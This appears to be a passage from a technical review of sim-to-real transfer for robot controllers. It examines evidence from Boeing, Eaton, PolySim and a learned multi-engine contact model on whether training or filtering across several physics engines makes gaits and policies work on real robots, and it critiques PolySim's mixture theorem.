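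Boeing compared eight gaits evolved in several engines with eight evolved in one engine each. All eight multi-engine gaits walked on the real robot, and six did about as well as a gait designed by hand. Only one single-engine gait, evolved in ODE, walked. Another sometimes managed half a step, which Boeing attributed to luck. Even counting the half step as a success, a split as uneven as 8 of 8 against 2 of 8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

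None of the engines predicted the robot's footprints closely, so one accurate engine cannot explain why the gaits succeeded. Boeing's explanation is that a gait trained in several engines cannot benefit from forcing a foot deep into the floor, because the same overlap is unlikely to help in every engine.

The arithmetic supports him as long as the engines fail independently. Each run tested 10,000 to 15,000 gaits. If a useless gait has a 1% chance of appearing to work in any one engine, about 100 of 10,000 such gaits will appear to work in a single engine, but the chance that any of them will appear to work in all four is only 1 in 10,000. If one gait in a thousand exploits a flaw that all four engines share, however, about ten of the 10,000 will still appear to work in all of them.

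At one point during evolution, Boeing saw the scores rise in three engines and fall in the fourth. The fourth might have been wrong, or the other three might have shared a mistaken assumption, for example by using the same collision detection method. He points out that only tests on the real robot could settle which explanation was right.

His experiment lacks an important comparison with gaits evolved in a single engine whose friction, timing and masses varied at random. Any variation discourages a gait that depends on exact timing, so the benefit may have come from variation in general. In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (2012), Boeing and Bräunl themselves describe the engines as a source of variation that makes controllers robust. Using five engines also takes about four and a half times as long as using one.

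### A second engine as a filter

A method that takes less computation is to train in one engine and use another only to reject bad results. Eaton's *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016) did this with ball kicks for the Nao humanoid robot. The kicks evolved in V-REP, running Bullet, and then had to work in Webots, which is based on ODE.

Eaton picked ten kicks at random from one evolutionary run. Each was the best of its generation and worked well in Bullet. He then tried all ten in Webots and on the robot, including those that Webots would have rejected.

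| Result in Webots (ODE) | Kicks | Stable on the robot | Not stable on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sometimes fell or wobbled | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always unstable | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Of the five kicks that did badly in Webots, four made the real robot fall, and one struck the ball well but left the robot unsteady. Filtering out these five raised the share of kicks that were stable on the robot from four in ten to four in five, without rejecting any stable kick. The sample is small, and kicks from one evolutionary run resemble one another, so these ten provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. Eaton also slowed the movements on the robot, which made them more likely to work.

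The benefit may not be due entirely to ODE. The two packages had slightly different models of the Nao, and V-REP's model had known errors in the centre of mass of some parts. Testing in Webots would have exposed a kick that relied on those errors even if both packages had used the same engine.

A filter can't improve a policy, so it fails if every candidate relies on the same artifact. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because someone who screens a thousand kicks in Webots, which runs on ODE, and keeps the best is starting to optimise for ODE's errors too.

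### PolySim's results

PolySim trains one neural network in several simulators at once. Lei and colleagues taught a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid 14 movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, then ran the policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot's body strayed on average more than 50 cm from the intended motion. The table gives success rates.

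| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The most striking result was for a movement called "Kobe". Policies trained in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim alone, with randomised parameters, succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, as did policies trained in both. Adding Genesis to the training raised the success rate to 100%.

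That movement isn't typical. Lei and colleagues report that joint training in all three simulators improved average success in MuJoCo by 44.3 percentage points over training in Genesis alone, 6.4 over Isaac Gym and 52.8 over Isaac Sim, which puts the joint result at about 56%. Their abstract gives only the largest gain, over the simulator whose policies did worst. The percentages fit ten attempts at each of the 14 movements. If that was the number of attempts, the gain over Isaac Gym, the best single simulator, is 79 successes against 70 out of 140, which could easily be chance.

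Joint training helped more with transfer to Isaac Gym. Policies trained only in Isaac Sim succeeded there 14% of the time and those trained only in Genesis 4%, while policies trained in both succeeded 40% of the time. But in MuJoCo, policies trained in both succeeded only 10% of the time, slightly less than those trained in Genesis alone. When Lei and colleagues trained policies in one simulator after another instead of jointly, the policies partly forgot what they had learned in the earlier ones.

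Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, so the three simulators contain only two engines. Yet policies transferred between the two PhysX simulators only 32% and 14% of the time, compared with 60% and 72% between Isaac Sim and Genesis. The two PhysX simulators evidently differ more from each other than Isaac Sim does from Genesis, perhaps in their motor models, settings or PhysX versions. PolySim is therefore good evidence for training in varied simulations, but weaker evidence that the variety has to come from different engines.

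Lei and colleagues don't say what Genesis's rigid-body solver derives from. If it resembles MuJoCo's, adding Genesis made training more like the test, and MuJoCo differed less from the training engines than it seems. Policies trained only in Genesis did poorly in MuJoCo on average, which is some evidence against a close match, although other differences could hide a similarity between the solvers. The comparison for the Kobe movement doesn't include training in Genesis alone, so Genesis might have been enough by itself.

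Lei and colleagues also ran jointly trained policies on a real G1 robot and report success in every case. They don't compare these policies with single-simulator ones on the robot, so the result shows that the method works on hardware but not that the extra simulators were necessary.

### PolySim's theorem

The PolySim paper also states a theorem that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. This is false as worded, because it covers any mixture, and mixing a perfect simulator, which has no gap, with a poor one can only increase the gap. The proof avoids this problem by using the most favourable weights and assuming that some mixture is closer to reality than any individual simulator.

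The assumption is harder to satisfy than the paper's diagram of a mixture lying between its simulators suggests. Suppose a real ball rebounds to 50 cm, while one engine predicts 40 cm and another 70 cm. Their average prediction is 55 cm, which is closer than either. But the theorem's mixture picks one engine at random for each step, so the ball rebounds to 40 cm or 70 cm and never to 55 cm. With equal weights, the expected error is

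$$\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(20) = 15 \text{ cm}$$

This is worse than using the first engine alone. When real motion and both engines are deterministic, no mixture can beat the better engine in any single situation. But a mixture can have a smaller worst-case error if the engines fail in different situations. For example, if one engine is wrong by 20 cm on hard floors and exact on soft ones, and the other is the reverse, an equal mixture is wrong by 10 cm on both.

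Another gap in the proof is that it compares upper bounds, using the same $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ factor as before, and then treats the single-simulator bound as if some policy reached it. As in the standing robot example, the true loss can be far below the bound, so a smaller upper bound for the mixture doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

The theorem also describes a different procedure from PolySim's. It assumes that the simulator switches at random between steps, but *PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that each simulated robot in PolySim stays in one simulator during training. Optimisation bias explains the benefit better, because a policy that has to score well in several simulators can't rely on the errors of one, even if no mixture of them is closer to reality.

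### Errors that every engine shares

Son and colleagues address the case where no available engine is right. They trained one neural network on 251,000 simulated trajectories from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Two adjustable numbers set which engine's contact behaviour the network imitates, and values in between produce behaviour that none of the four engines has.

In one recorded box toss, the closest that any of the four engines came to the real landing point, at any mass tested, was 7.0 mm. Son and colleagues reduced this error to 0.1 mm by adjusting the two numbers to fit the known landing point. Recordings not used in the fit are a better test. On those, the in-between settings reduced the prediction error by 20.4% for a walking G1 and 8.1% for tossed boxes, compared with the best single-engine setting.

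The network can blend the four engines' contact behaviour, but it can't reproduce physical effects that all four lack. Son and colleagues give bending bodies and slack in the motors' gears as examples. A learned simulator may also add its own errors, as the ANYmal audit found.

Engines in common use do share some errors. PhysX and MuJoCo were both far off on the bouncing rubber ball in 2026, and the Cassie robot's feet twisted too sharply in both MuJoCo and Drake when it landed on its heels. A policy that learned to turn quickly by pivoting on the heels could score well in both MuJoCo and Drake, pass a transfer test between them in either direction, and still fail on a robot whose feet touch the ground over an area.
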